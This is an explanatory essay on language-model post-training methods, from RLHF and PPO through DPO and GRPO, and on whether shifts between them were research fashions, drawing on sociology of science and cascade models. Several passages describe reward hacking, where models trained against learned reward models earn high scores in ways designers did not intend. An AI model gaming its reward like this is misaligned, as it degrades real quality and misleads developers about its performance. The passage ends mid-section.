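# Method fashions in post-training and their effect on AI safety research

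## What is post-training, and which methods has it used?

Post-training is all the training developers give a language model after it has learned to predict text. It turns a program that continues documents into one that answers questions, follows instructions, declines some requests and works through long problems. The preferred methods have changed several times since 2017. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people prefer, was the standard method by 2022. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a simpler way to use the same kind of data, replaced it in much open research from late 2023. Since 2025, attention has shifted to reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

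Some of these changes may have been method fashions, meaning rapid shifts of research effort to one method before there is enough evidence that it is better. This matters for safety because many safety researchers study or try to repair whichever training method is current. A safety research agenda is a sustained programme of questions and methods aimed at making AI systems safe. One example is work on reward models that give high scores to bad answers. The practical value of this work depends on laboratories continuing to train with reward models.

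### Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning

Pretraining comes first. Developers break a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adjust the network's parameters $\theta$ so that it gives high probability to each token $x_j$ in view of the tokens before it. In symbols, they minimise

$$-\sum_j \log \pi_\theta(x_j \mid x_{<j}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model. (The letter stands for "policy", the reinforcement learning word for a rule that chooses actions. Here the actions are tokens.) Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give the scale for Meta's Llama 3: more than 15 trillion tokens of text.

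Pretraining produces a base model, which makes a poor assistant. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gives the base version of Llama 3.1 405B the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline in an internet gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built by post-training the same base model, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped. The base model already had the knowledge. On what Lambert calls the elicitation view, post-training mostly draws out abilities that the model gained in pretraining, though Lambert expects this view to hold only for lighter recipes and not for the compute-heavy ones at the frontier.

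Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest kind of post-training. It trains the model on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good answers written by people or a stronger model. Developers keep the pretraining loss but usually apply it only to the answer, so that the model learns to respond rather than to imitate users. SFT is limited because it has no way to mark another answer as worse than the demonstrated one.

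### Preference data and the reward model

Comparisons fill that gap and are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, a student asks how to reply to a professor about a late assignment. One answer is a polite apology with a new deadline, and the other advises the student to say they were busy and let the professor deal with it. A labeller picks the first, and the resulting record contains the prompt $x$, the preferred answer $y_w$ and the rejected answer $y_l$.

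A reward model is a network that reads a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, $r(x,y)$. To fit it, developers assume that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula for pairwise contests from 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If two answers have equal scores, the formula predicts an even split among labellers. If one answer scores a point higher, the formula predicts that 73% will choose it, and if it scores two points higher, 88%. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change it (the derivation of DPO depends on this). Developers then minimise $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the whole dataset, which pushes the preferred answer's score above the rejected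 one's.

The modern form of this idea goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which applied it to Atari games and simulated robots, not language. Contractors watched pairs of clips of an agent's behaviour, each a second or two long, and chose the better one. A reward model learned from these choices while a reinforcement learning algorithm trained the agent to increase the reward the model predicted. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach behaviours that had no ready-made reward formula, such as a backflip. Christiano and colleagues found that continuing to collect comparisons during training stopped the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

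Five years later OpenAI applied the approach to GPT-3. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), about 40 contractors wrote demonstrations and ranked model outputs. The SFT dataset had about 13,000 prompts and the reward model's dataset had 33,000. The contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons. They agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the reward model had to reduce a fair amount of disagreement to a single score for each answer.

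### The KL penalty and PPO

Once there is a reward model, RLHF trains the language model to maximise expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from a reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\, y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is usually a frozen copy of the SFT model. The KL divergence is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over answers sampled from the model being trained. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the trained model puts more probability on answers that are unlikely under the reference model. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence.

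The reward model is a proxy, and it is accurate only on text similar to its training data. Without a penalty for drift, a model can find answers that score very well but read badly. Overoptimisation means pushing a proxy reward so far that the quality it stands for falls, and Ouyang and colleagues added the KL penalty to limit it. A related term, reward hacking, means earning reward in a way the designers did not intend.

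Developers can't simply differentiate this objective, because generating text means picking discrete tokens. Reinforcement learning gets round the problem by having the model write answers, scoring them, and then making the tokens of better answers more likely. The weight on each token is its advantage, $A_t$. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, define this as the return expected after an action minus the average return from the same point. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm from 2017, maximises

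$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big),$$

where $\rho_t$ is the token's probability now divided by its probability when the model wrote it. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.2. Once a good token has become 20% more likely than it was, making it likelier still earns nothing, and this keeps single updates from running away.

PPO estimates the advantage with a value model, another network that predicts the final reward from a partly written answer. PPO-based RLHF therefore needs prompts (OpenAI used 31,000), a reward model and the preference data to train it, a reference model and a value model. OpenAI called the models it trained this way InstructGPT. Labellers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

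### AI feedback and Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), the AI company Anthropic replaced human labels of harmfulness with a model's own, guided by a short list of written principles. In the first stage, researchers take a model trained only to be helpful and give it prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. They instruct it to criticise each answer in light of a principle and rewrite it, repeating this several times with principles drawn at random. They then fine-tune a pretrained model on the final revisions.

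In the second stage, this new model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and an AI judge picks the one that better fits a principle. The researchers combine these choices with human comparisons for helpfulness, train a reward model on both, and run reinforcement learning much as before. The method requires about ten principles, a helpful model to start from, harmful prompts and the human helpfulness data. Ordinary RLHF needed tens of thousands of human labels. Bai and colleagues warned that automating supervision further could obscure how a system makes decisions.

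### How DPO removes the reward model

DPO starts from the same KL-penalised objective and does some algebra on it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use the known fact that for any reward function the objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

In words: take the reference model's probabilities, scale up the answers with high reward, and divide by $Z(x)$ so that everything sums to one. Nobody can use this formula directly, since $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. But taking logarithms and rearranging expresses the reward through the model itself:

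$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Now put this into the Bradley–Terry formula, which uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to one prompt. The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for both answers, so it cancels. What remains is the DPO loss. It is shortest in terms of the log-ratio $h_\theta(x,y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$, which is positive when the model in training gives an answer more probability than the reference model does:

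$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\, h_\theta(x,y_w) - \beta\, h_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

This is the reward model's loss with a log-ratio in place of $r$. The language model serves as its own reward model, and training raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. DPO needs a fixed set of preference pairs and a reference model, but no separate reward model, no value model and no new text from the model during training. This largely explains its appeal to groups with small budgets.

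The derivation shows that DPO and RLHF share an optimum if people's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, but it leaves open whether training on a limited, fixed set of preference pairs gets near that optimum. The original experiments used models of at most 6 billion parameters.

### GRPO and rewards that a program can check

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) goes back to reinforcement learning and removes a different component, the value model. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), noting that PPO's value model is typically about as large as the language model itself and so takes a great deal of memory. GRPO has the model write a group of $G$ answers to the same question and compares them with one another:

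$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

If a model writes four answers to a mathematics problem and only the first and last are correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 1. Subtracting their mean (0.5) and dividing by their standard deviation (also 0.5) gives advantages of +1, −1, −1, +1. Training then makes every token in the correct answers more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely. If only one answer were correct, its advantage would be about +1.73 and the others' about −0.58, so a rare correct answer is reinforced more strongly. If all four are right or all are wrong, the rewards don't differ and the model learns nothing from the problem.

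The rest of the objective is PPO's clipped expression, averaged over the tokens of each answer and then over the group, with the KL penalty subtracted from it directly:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\Big\{ \min\big(\rho_{i,t} A_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon) A_i\big) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big\}\right].$$

GRPO needs prompts, a way to score answers, and a reference model if the KL penalty is kept. *DeepSeekMath* used a learned reward model to score answers. One variant used process supervision, which rewards the steps of a solution, not only its final answer.

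Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) names a source of reward, though people often treat it as the same thing as GRPO. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) coined the term in *Tülu 3* for training in which the model earns reward only if a program confirms that its answer is correct. RLVR requires prompts with known answers or tests, and the checking program. The open recipe in *Tülu 3* ran SFT, then DPO, then RLVR, and the stages improved different abilities. For the largest model, accuracy on the MATH benchmark fell from 63.4% after SFT to 59.9% after DPO, then rose to 67.3% after RLVR. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat quality, DPO supplied nearly all of the gain, raising the win rate from 30.4% to 49.8%.

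DeepSeek then combined GRPO with checkable rewards at large scale. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a first model, R1-Zero, trained without SFT. Its reward was the sum of a correctness score, based on matching answers or running code against test cases, and a score for presenting the reasoning in a set format. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek did not use neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had observed reward hacking with such models in large training runs.

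DeepSeek returned to learned rewards for R1 itself, the model meant for general use. Although R1 made RLVR famous, its safety training still relied on a reward model. After a small round of SFT, a round of reinforcement learning and a second round of SFT, the final stage combined rule-based rewards with two reward models. The helpfulness model was trained on 66,000 preference pairs labelled by another DeepSeek model, and the safety model on 106,000 prompts with answers marked safe or unsafe. DeepSeek used these preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, since longer use could lead to reward hacking.

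The KL penalty shrank over time. Its coefficient was 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.001 in *DeepSeek-R1*, where the developers also replaced the reference model with the latest version of the trained model every 400 steps. Later projects such as *AgentMath* (2025) and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) omit the penalty. Two papers that report using GRPO may therefore use different training objectives.

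### What the recipes of 2026 combine

Published recipes now use most of these methods in sequence, and many add a final step, multi-teacher on-policy distillation. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes answers and a teacher model provides the training signal on them. In the multi-teacher version, developers first train several specialists, each with its own SFT and reinforcement learning, then merge their skills into one student. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) lists SFT, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the training of twelve specialists, and then distillation. NVIDIA's pipeline in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) is similar. In *IronLLM* (2026), a project on very small models, the specialists guide the student token by token, while automated checkers score its complete answers.

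The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline with only two specialists, one for agentic tasks and one for alignment. Alignment training therefore happens in a separate model, and its effects have to persist after the merge. Published recipes give only a partial view of the field. Lambert reports that laboratories are far from unanimous about distillation, and that the developers of the most complex models, including ChatGPT and Claude, have not published full details of their training.

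### Four parts that change independently

A method's name covers several choices. *DeepSeekMath* separates three: the source of the data, the reward function and the algorithm. It also distinguishes between training on the current model's outputs and training on an earlier model's outputs. If that distinction counts as a separate choice, a method has four parts: where the reward comes from, what data the method needs, which loss function turns reward into updates, and whether the model trains on its own fresh outputs.

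| Year | Work | Source of the reward | Data | Loss or algorithm | Fresh outputs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Christiano and colleagues | Model of human choices | Comparisons of short clips | Earlier policy-gradient algorithms (A2C, TRPO) | Yes |
| 2022 | Ouyang and colleagues | Model of human rankings | Demonstrations, rankings, prompts | PPO with KL penalty | Yes |
| 2022 | Bai and colleagues | Model of AI choices (harm) and human choices (help) | Principles, prompts, helpfulness comparisons | Reinforcement learning, as in RLHF | Yes |
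| 2023 | Rafailov and colleagues | Preference labels, used directly | Fixed preference pairs | DPO loss | No |
| 2024 | *DeepSeekMath* | Learned reward model | Mathematics questions | GRPO with KL penalty | Yes |
| 2025 | *DeepSeek-R1* (R1-Zero) | Checking program | Questions with known answers or tests | GRPO with small KL penalty | Yes |
| 2026 | *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (final stage) | Specialist teachers | Prompts, trained specialists | On-policy distillation | Yes |

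Some steps in this history changed mainly one part of the method. Constitutional AI changed who judged harm and left the reinforcement learning stage largely alone. R1-Zero kept the algorithm from DeepSeekMath but computed the reward with a program instead of a learned model. But moving from PPO to DPO both changed the loss and gave up fresh outputs, so comparing the two directly doesn't show which change mattered.

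*DeepSeekMath* compares two ways of fine-tuning a model on its own correct answers. In one version, the answers were sampled from the frozen starting model, and in the other, from the current model as it trained. Both versions used the same rule for correctness and the same loss, so the comparison isolates the effect of fresh answers. The two performed alike early on, when the current model was still close to the starting model, but the version with fresh answers performed clearly better later.

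Freshness also comes in degrees. R1-Zero's training produced 8,192 answers at a time and split them into 16 batches, so the model had been updated fifteen times by the time it trained on the last batch. At the other end, Lambert and colleagues built many of their DPO pairs from answers by the SFT model they were about to train, so the data was fresh at the start and grew staler as training went on.

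Separating the algorithm from the reward also helps identify the source of a safety problem. DeepSeek encountered reward hacking when it used GRPO with learned reward models, and it responded by changing the reward or limiting its use while keeping GRPO. A laboratory that used those reward models with PPO should expect similar trouble, whereas one that kept GRPO but switched to a checking program would face the weaknesses of the checker instead.

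## What distinguishes a scientific bandwagon from ordinary progress?

The speed of a shift to a new method doesn't show whether the shift was a fashion, because researchers sometimes adopt merely popular methods as quickly as better ones. Sociologists and economists have studied this problem for decades, mostly in fields far from machine learning.

### Oncogenes and the standardised package

*The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research* (Fujimura, 1988) defines a scientific bandwagon as large numbers of people, laboratories and organisations committing their resources to one approach to a problem. Fujimura, a sociologist, studied American cancer research up to 1986 through interviews, observation in university and company laboratories, and documents ranging from journal articles to supply catalogues.

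Until the mid-1970s, researchers studied cancer through hormones, chemicals, radiation, viruses and the immune system, but could not test theories about it at the molecular level. In 1973, molecular biologists joined DNA from two different species. By 1977, they could also copy foreign genes in bacteria and sequence them faster. Oncogene theory, which depended on these recombinant DNA techniques, followed shortly afterward. It holds that certain normal genes in our cells can turn into genes that cause cancer.

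Fujimura argues that the theory and the techniques spread together as a standardised package. The theory supplied questions and a way to interpret the answers, and the techniques supplied experiments that almost any biology laboratory could run. A manual of recipes came out in 1982. One laboratory received so many requests for its gene probes that a technician worked full-time sending them out, until the laboratory gave its stock to a non-profit collection that charged only for maintenance and shipping. Walter Gilbert, a co-inventor of one sequencing method, described a student with no sequencing experience who sequenced about 1,000 bases of DNA in seven months. A training method published with working code and a ready dataset is a similar package.

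Groups joined the bandwagon for different reasons. Tumour virologists had found viral genes that caused cancer in laboratory animals, but nobody had traced a naturally occurring tumour to them, and critics were attacking the federal programme that paid for the work. Oncogenes gave these virologists a way to connect their work to human cancer, and gave molecular biologists entry to a well-funded field. The director of the National Cancer Institute, Vincent DeVita, could present oncogenes as the return on almost $1 billion of past spending on virus research, and found them much easier to explain to Congress than molecular genetics. Students saw a chance at grants, jobs and quick publications, and one switched from immunology after a professor pointed out where the funding was.

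The National Institutes of Health recorded 54 oncogene projects worth $5.5 million in 1983 and 648 worth $103.2 million in 1987. Some of that growth may be relabelling, since 1983 was the first year the category existed. But funding for the broader category of genetic manipulation in cancer research also rose, from $16.3 million in 1977 to $194.4 million in 1987. Fujimura writes that by 1984 researchers were joining "primarily because it was a bandwagon". Earlier joiners had created jobs, suppliers, grants and trained staff, which made oncogenes the safe choice for a new investigator. One senior scientist complained that young researchers, who needed fast data to win grants, were avoiding the hard fundamental problems.

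The scientists who joined the oncogene bandwagon may have been right to do so. In 1984 *Science* still called the evidence on human cancers circumstantial, but oncogenes turned out to be important in human cancer. J. Michael Bishop, one of the theory's chief promoters, shared a Nobel Prize in 1989 for work on the origin of oncogenes. Fujimura explains why the approach spread but doesn't judge whether it deserved to, and leaves open whether packages matter as much in other bandwagons. *Review of Joan M. Fujimura, Crafting Science* objects that Fujimura's later book on the subject treats the choice of research priorities without a moral perspective.

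*A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements* (Frickel and Gross, 2005) is broader but has the same gap, because a movement could meet all of its social conditions for success and still rest on a mistake. The paper groups bandwagons with new disciplines, subfields and schools of thought. Drawing partly on research into social movements, it offers four propositions about the social conditions in which such a movement emerges, gains prestige and becomes institutionally stable. Keeping those three outcomes apart is useful because a method can dominate conference papers for a year without acquiring the courses, jobs and maintained software that would keep it in use.

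### Fashions and overselling

Fashions also need turnover. *Management Fashion* (Abrahamson, 1996) defines a management fashion as a fairly short-lived shared belief, spread by fashion setters such as consultancies, gurus, business schools and the business press, that some technique leads rational progress in management. Managers have to look both rational, by using efficient means to important ends, and progressive, by using new and improved techniques. If everyone agreed on the best technique for too long, there would seem to be no progress.

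Quality circles, in which workers meet to discuss how to improve a product, are Abrahamson's main example. By one estimate, 90% of Fortune 500 companies adopted them between 1980 and 1982. In a later survey, more than 80% of the Fortune 500 companies that adopted them in the 1980s had abandoned them by 1987. The number of articles about them peaked in 1983 and had fallen to its earlier level by 1986.

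A technique can rise and fall in popularity without being a fashion. Abrahamson points out that a regulator may require it and then stop, or the problem it addressed may go away. Even demand for a fashionable technique often has a real technical or economic cause, such as tougher foreign competition. Some readers took his earlier article as an exposé of gullible managers, and Abrahamson replied in *Management fashion, academic fashion, and enduring truths* (1996) that management fashions deserve serious attention because they are more than psychology. A training method may likewise meet a real need, such as saving memory, and still attract far more confidence than its results justify.

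Even a correct theory can attract a bandwagon. Claude Shannon founded information theory in 1948 as a mathematical account of sending messages over noisy channels. By the mid-1950s people were applying it to birdsong, and mentioning it was often a shortcut to research funding, according to the Shannon biography *A Mind at Play* (Soni and Goodman, 2017, chapter "TMI"). In 1955 the chairman of the engineers' group for information theory asked in its newsletter whether members should extend their interests to management, biology and psychology. Shannon responded in 1956 with an editorial, "The Bandwagon", warning that the theory had "perhaps been ballooned to an importance beyond its actual accomplishments".

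Shannon trusted the mathematics of information theory and expected many of its concepts to prove useful in other fields. But he objected that people were translating its terms into new subjects without doing the slow experimental work that each new use required. He asked for a few first-rate papers instead of many half-finished ones. By this standard, evidence for a method covers only the uses that people have tested. The first DPO experiments, for instance, used small models, so DPO's performance on much larger ones had to be shown separately.

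### How sensible people can follow each other into a mistake

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows that a bandwagon can go wrong without careerism or hype, even among people who reason perfectly well and care only about being right. An informational cascade begins when a person's best choice is to copy earlier choices, whatever their own evidence suggests.

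Suppose a field is choosing between an old method and a new one, and each is equally likely to be better. Each researcher runs a trial, which points to the better method 70% of the time. They choose one after another, and each sees the earlier researchers' choices but not their trial results. Anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced flips a coin.

The first researcher follows their own trial and is right with probability 0.7. If the second researcher's trial agrees with the first one's choice, the second makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the evidence is balanced and the coin decides. This gives three possible results after two people:

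$$P(\text{both right}) = 0.7 \times (0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.5) = 0.595$$

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = 0.3 \times (0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.5) = 0.195$$

$$P(\text{split}) = 1 - 0.595 - 0.195 = 0.21$$

For trials of any accuracy $p$, the formulas are $p(p+1)/2$, $(1-p)(2-p)/2$ and $p(1-p)$.

Now suppose the first two researchers chose the new method, and the third runs a trial that favours the old one. Combining all this evidence still gives the new method a 57% chance of being better:

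$$\frac{0.595 \times 0.3}{0.595 \times 0.3 + 0.195 \times 0.7} \approx 0.57.$$

If the first two researchers adopt a new method, the third adopts it too, whatever their own trial showed. The fourth therefore learns nothing from the third's choice and is in the same position, as is everyone after. A thousand adopters then provide no more evidence than the first two did. If only one of the first two adopts it, their choices cancel out and the third is in the same position as the first.

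The first two researchers to try a method therefore start a correct cascade with probability 0.595 and a wrong one with probability 0.195, so about a quarter of all cascades (0.195 out of 0.79) are wrong. A researcher working alone would be wrong 30% of the time, so following the crowd is only slightly more reliable. If eleven researchers shared their trial results instead, a simple majority would be right 92% of the time. In some wrong cascades everyone adopts an inferior new method, and in others everyone rejects a good one because the first two people to try it were unlucky.

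Cascades are also fragile. If someone publishes one more equally accurate trial and it favours the old method, the next researcher whose own trial also favours the old method gives the new one only a 36% chance of being better, and switches back. Bikhchandani and colleagues contrast this with bandwagons in which people gain directly from doing what others do, which grow more robust the longer they last. Fujimura's oncogene researchers were in this second kind of bandwagon by 1984, since every new supplier and job made working on something else less attractive. A shift was therefore probably a cascade if one good negative result can reverse it. If it survives many negative results, people are probably sustaining it to protect their investments.

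There is some evidence of this behaviour outside the theoretical model. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) cites a field experiment in which professionals at the Chicago Board of Trade followed other people's incorrect choices instead of their own information. Researchers should do better than the people in the model, because they can see each other's published results as well as their choices. But when a laboratory announces which method it used for its main AI model without comparing it with the alternatives, outsiders see only the choice.

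### What collapsing subfields had in common

In *Limited diffusion of scientific knowledge forecasts collapse*, Kang, Danziger and colleagues (2025) looked for an early warning of a scientific bubble in citation records. They built a subfield around each of 28,504 papers by elite biomedical scientists, using the similar-article search of PubMed, a database of medical literature. The subfields contained nearly 1.9 million papers, with more than 80 million citations between papers.

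They then used a neural network to place papers on two maps. Papers are close together on the scientific map if they have related subject headings, and on the social map if their authors belong to the same circles of collaborators. The diffusion index is the average distance on a map between a subfield's papers and the papers that cited them over a two-year window, where distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two papers' positions. If a subfield has many citations but a low diffusion index on the social map, most of those citations come from people socially close to its authors.

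Kang and colleagues measured how much each subfield's yearly citations changed over two years and standardised the change against the subfield's own history. They counted a drop as a collapse if it was in the lowest 0.5% of all such changes and citations kept falling on average afterwards. They found 4,480 collapses, or 15.7% of the subfields. With a stricter threshold of 0.1%, they found 918.

A subfield in the lowest tenth for social diffusion had a 77.5% chance of avoiding collapse for 20 years after its founding paper, compared with 86.3% for the middle group and 90.9% for the highest tenth. After adjusting for age, size, growth, citations and retractions, Kang and colleagues found that going from one standard deviation above average social diffusion to one below raised the odds of collapse by 74% (95% confidence interval 44% to 111%). Their coefficient for scientific diffusion implies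 a smaller increase of about 50%. They suggest that close-knit groups share assumptions, methods and materials, which makes their results harder for outsiders to repeat. Low scientific diffusion, meaning a failure to spread to other topics, is less worrying, since a breast cancer treatment can be valuable without also treating heart disease.

Two papers illustrate the pattern. In 2002 Piero Anversa's group published evidence that the heart contains stem cells that might repair it. The paper received 55.4% of its 887 citations within five years, and its citations did not spread to more distant teams and topics over time. Other groups could not reproduce the early findings in this line of work, and in 2018 Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital recommended retracting more than 30 papers because of falsified or fabricated data. A 2000 paper on cancer immunotherapy, which helps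 the immune system attack tumours, received only 11.6% of its 2,469 citations in the first five years. Its citations came from steadily more distant teams and topics, and the field's pioneers won a Nobel Prize in 2018. The stem-cell case is an extreme example, however, because it involved fraud.

Researchers who published in a subfield just before it collapsed published less over the next five and ten years than those who had entered earlier. In more than 80% of collapsed subfields, papers still acknowledged new grants after the collapse.

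Even so, more than three-quarters of the least diffused subfields had survived to age 20, so a low diffusion score is weak evidence against any particular subfield. Kang and colleagues add that small, dense networks may be essential for starting risky projects, and that a bubble can grow out of honest enthusiasm. They also measured how much attention a subfield received, not whether its findings were true, and researchers may stop citing work because it has served its purpose.

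Applying the index to machine learning is harder still. Every subfield in the study grew from a paper by an elite biomedical scientist, and the maps depend on a standard vocabulary of medical subject headings. The analysis follows subfields over decades, while open post-training research moved from DPO to checkable rewards in just over a year. Companies that train the largest models may use a method heavily, or drop it, without leaving a trace in citations. The biggest difficulty is probably that software makes methods easy to adopt. An outside laboratory that takes up a stem-cell technique has to make it work at the bench, which partly tests it, whereas an outsider can run a new training method by changing a few lines of code. Wide social diffusion is therefore weaker evidence of independent scrutiny in machine learning than in medicine.

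### Four tests

Four questions help distinguish a method fashion from ordinary progress. The first and last matter most because they are about whether researchers adopted the method faster than the evidence justified. Whether a field learns more slowly when researchers crowd into one method is a separate issue.

1. Did comparative evidence precede adoption? The evidence that counts is a fair trial of the old and new methods, with similar data, computing budgets and effort spent on tuning, published before most of the field switched. Good results for the new method alone don't qualify. A method can fail this test and still be better, as oncogene theory's later success suggests, but its early adopters were guessing.

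2. Did researchers solve the old method's problem, or leave it? Recombinant DNA techniques made possible experiments that nobody could do before, which is a real solution. Many tumour virologists, on the other hand, turned away from viral oncogenes under criticism and budget cuts, before anyone had tied those genes to naturally occurring tumours. A problem that disappears from the literature in this way may come back with the next method.

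3. Did use spread beyond the originating network? It helps to look for groups with no shared authors, employer or funding that chose the method when they had a workable alternative. Given how cheap it is to copy code, groups that tried the method on their own data and reported where it failed should count for more than groups that kept the default settings.

4. Did independent replication keep pace? The stem-cell paper had nearly 500 citations by 2007, and citations of that kind show reliance on a result without showing that anybody has repeated it. For a training method, replication means that outsiders rerun the central comparison on other models and with several seeds, the numbers that fix a run's random choices. If a hundred papers build on a method and two have checked it, the field knows about as much as those two papers can tell it.

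## Why did the field move from PPO to DPO to GRPO?

DPO and GRPO were each public for months before they caught on, and each did so around the time somebody released an impressive open model trained with it. Low cost and ready-made software helped, but they explain the move away from PPO much better than the move from DPO to GRPO, which made training more expensive.

### DPO becomes a package, 2023–2024

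Rafailov and colleagues posted the DPO paper in May 2023. That August, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, added DPO to its training library, TRL, so anyone with a set of preference pairs could try it. But no well-known chatbot used it for another two months.

DPO had lacked good preference data, among other things. That autumn a public dataset called UltraFeedback appeared, containing GPT-4's ratings of several models' answers to about 64,000 prompts. Hugging Face used it with DPO to train Zephyr-7B, released in October. On MT-Bench, a test of chat quality, Zephyr scored higher than Meta's Llama 2 Chat, a model ten times its size that Meta had trained partly with PPO. In November the Allen Institute for AI applied DPO to a 70-billion-parameter model, Tülu 2, so the method no longer looked suitable only for small models.

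DPO was now a standardised package in Fujimura's sense, with a theory, a tool, a dataset and two models to imitate. But Zephyr's MT-Bench score was weak evidence that DPO worked better than PPO, because Zephyr and Llama 2 Chat had different base models and different training data. GPT-4 also graded MT-Bench, and Zephyr had been trained on GPT-4's preferences.

Many variants of DPO followed. IPO (October 2023) replaced DPO's logistic loss with a squared one, to stop training from pushing the probabilities of two answers ever further apart. KTO (February 2024) needed only single answers marked good or bad, not pairs. ORPO (March 2024) and SimPO (May 2024) dropped the reference model. As *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) points out, such variants typically need little compute, like DPO itself.

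Meta then adopted DPO for a much larger project, Llama 3 (July 2024). *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) reports that in each of six rounds, Meta sampled several answers per prompt, kept those a reward model scored highest, fine-tuned on them and then ran DPO. Meta used no online reinforcement learning, so the reward model served only to filter answers. The survey also reports that closed laboratories were still running many stages of RLHF in 2024. DPO therefore dominated open recipes, but perhaps not the field as a whole.

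### GRPO's quiet year

DeepSeek published GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* on 5 February 2024. Pan (2026), in *From RL Papers to Framework Code*, traced the histories of seven open-source libraries for reinforcement learning on language models. The first to add GRPO did so on 20 January 2025, 350 days after it was published and the same day DeepSeek released R1. The matching date may be a coincidence, since library code takes days to write and review, and DeepSeek had already used GRPO for its V3 model in December. *GRPO-RM* (2025), which adapts GRPO to another kind of network, credits the method to R1 instead of *DeepSeekMath*.

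A rival from the same month shows how much R1 mattered. RLOO, short for REINFORCE leave-one-out, also does without a value model. It compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt:

$$A_i^{\mathrm{RLOO}} = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j = \frac{G}{G-1}\big(r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)\big).$$

RLOO's advantage equals the numerator of GRPO's advantage multiplied by a constant. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards and uses PPO's clipping. For four answers with rewards 1, 0, 0, 1, RLOO gives advantages of +0.67, −0.67, −0.67, +0.67, while GRPO gives +1, −1, −1, +1.

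RLOO was in one of Pan's seven libraries by May 2024, eight months before GRPO was. Its memory savings and library support were not enough to make it the default, and unlike GRPO, it had no famous model behind it.

One comparison can't settle which algorithm is better, and R1's success doesn't show that GRPO was, because R1 also had a strong base model, checkable rewards and a lot of compute. Checkable rewards didn't require GRPO, since Tülu 3 had used PPO for its RLVR stage two months before R1. Researchers who wanted R1's results couldn't easily tell which part of the recipe had produced them, so copying all of it, including GRPO, was sensible.

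### What the GRPO variants change

Variants began to appear within two months of R1. By July 2025, the related-work section of *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) listed methods that discard uninformative answers, cut long ones short or learn only from correct ones. The variants that spread most widely make small changes to GRPO. The table shows five of them, with Pan's dates and counts.

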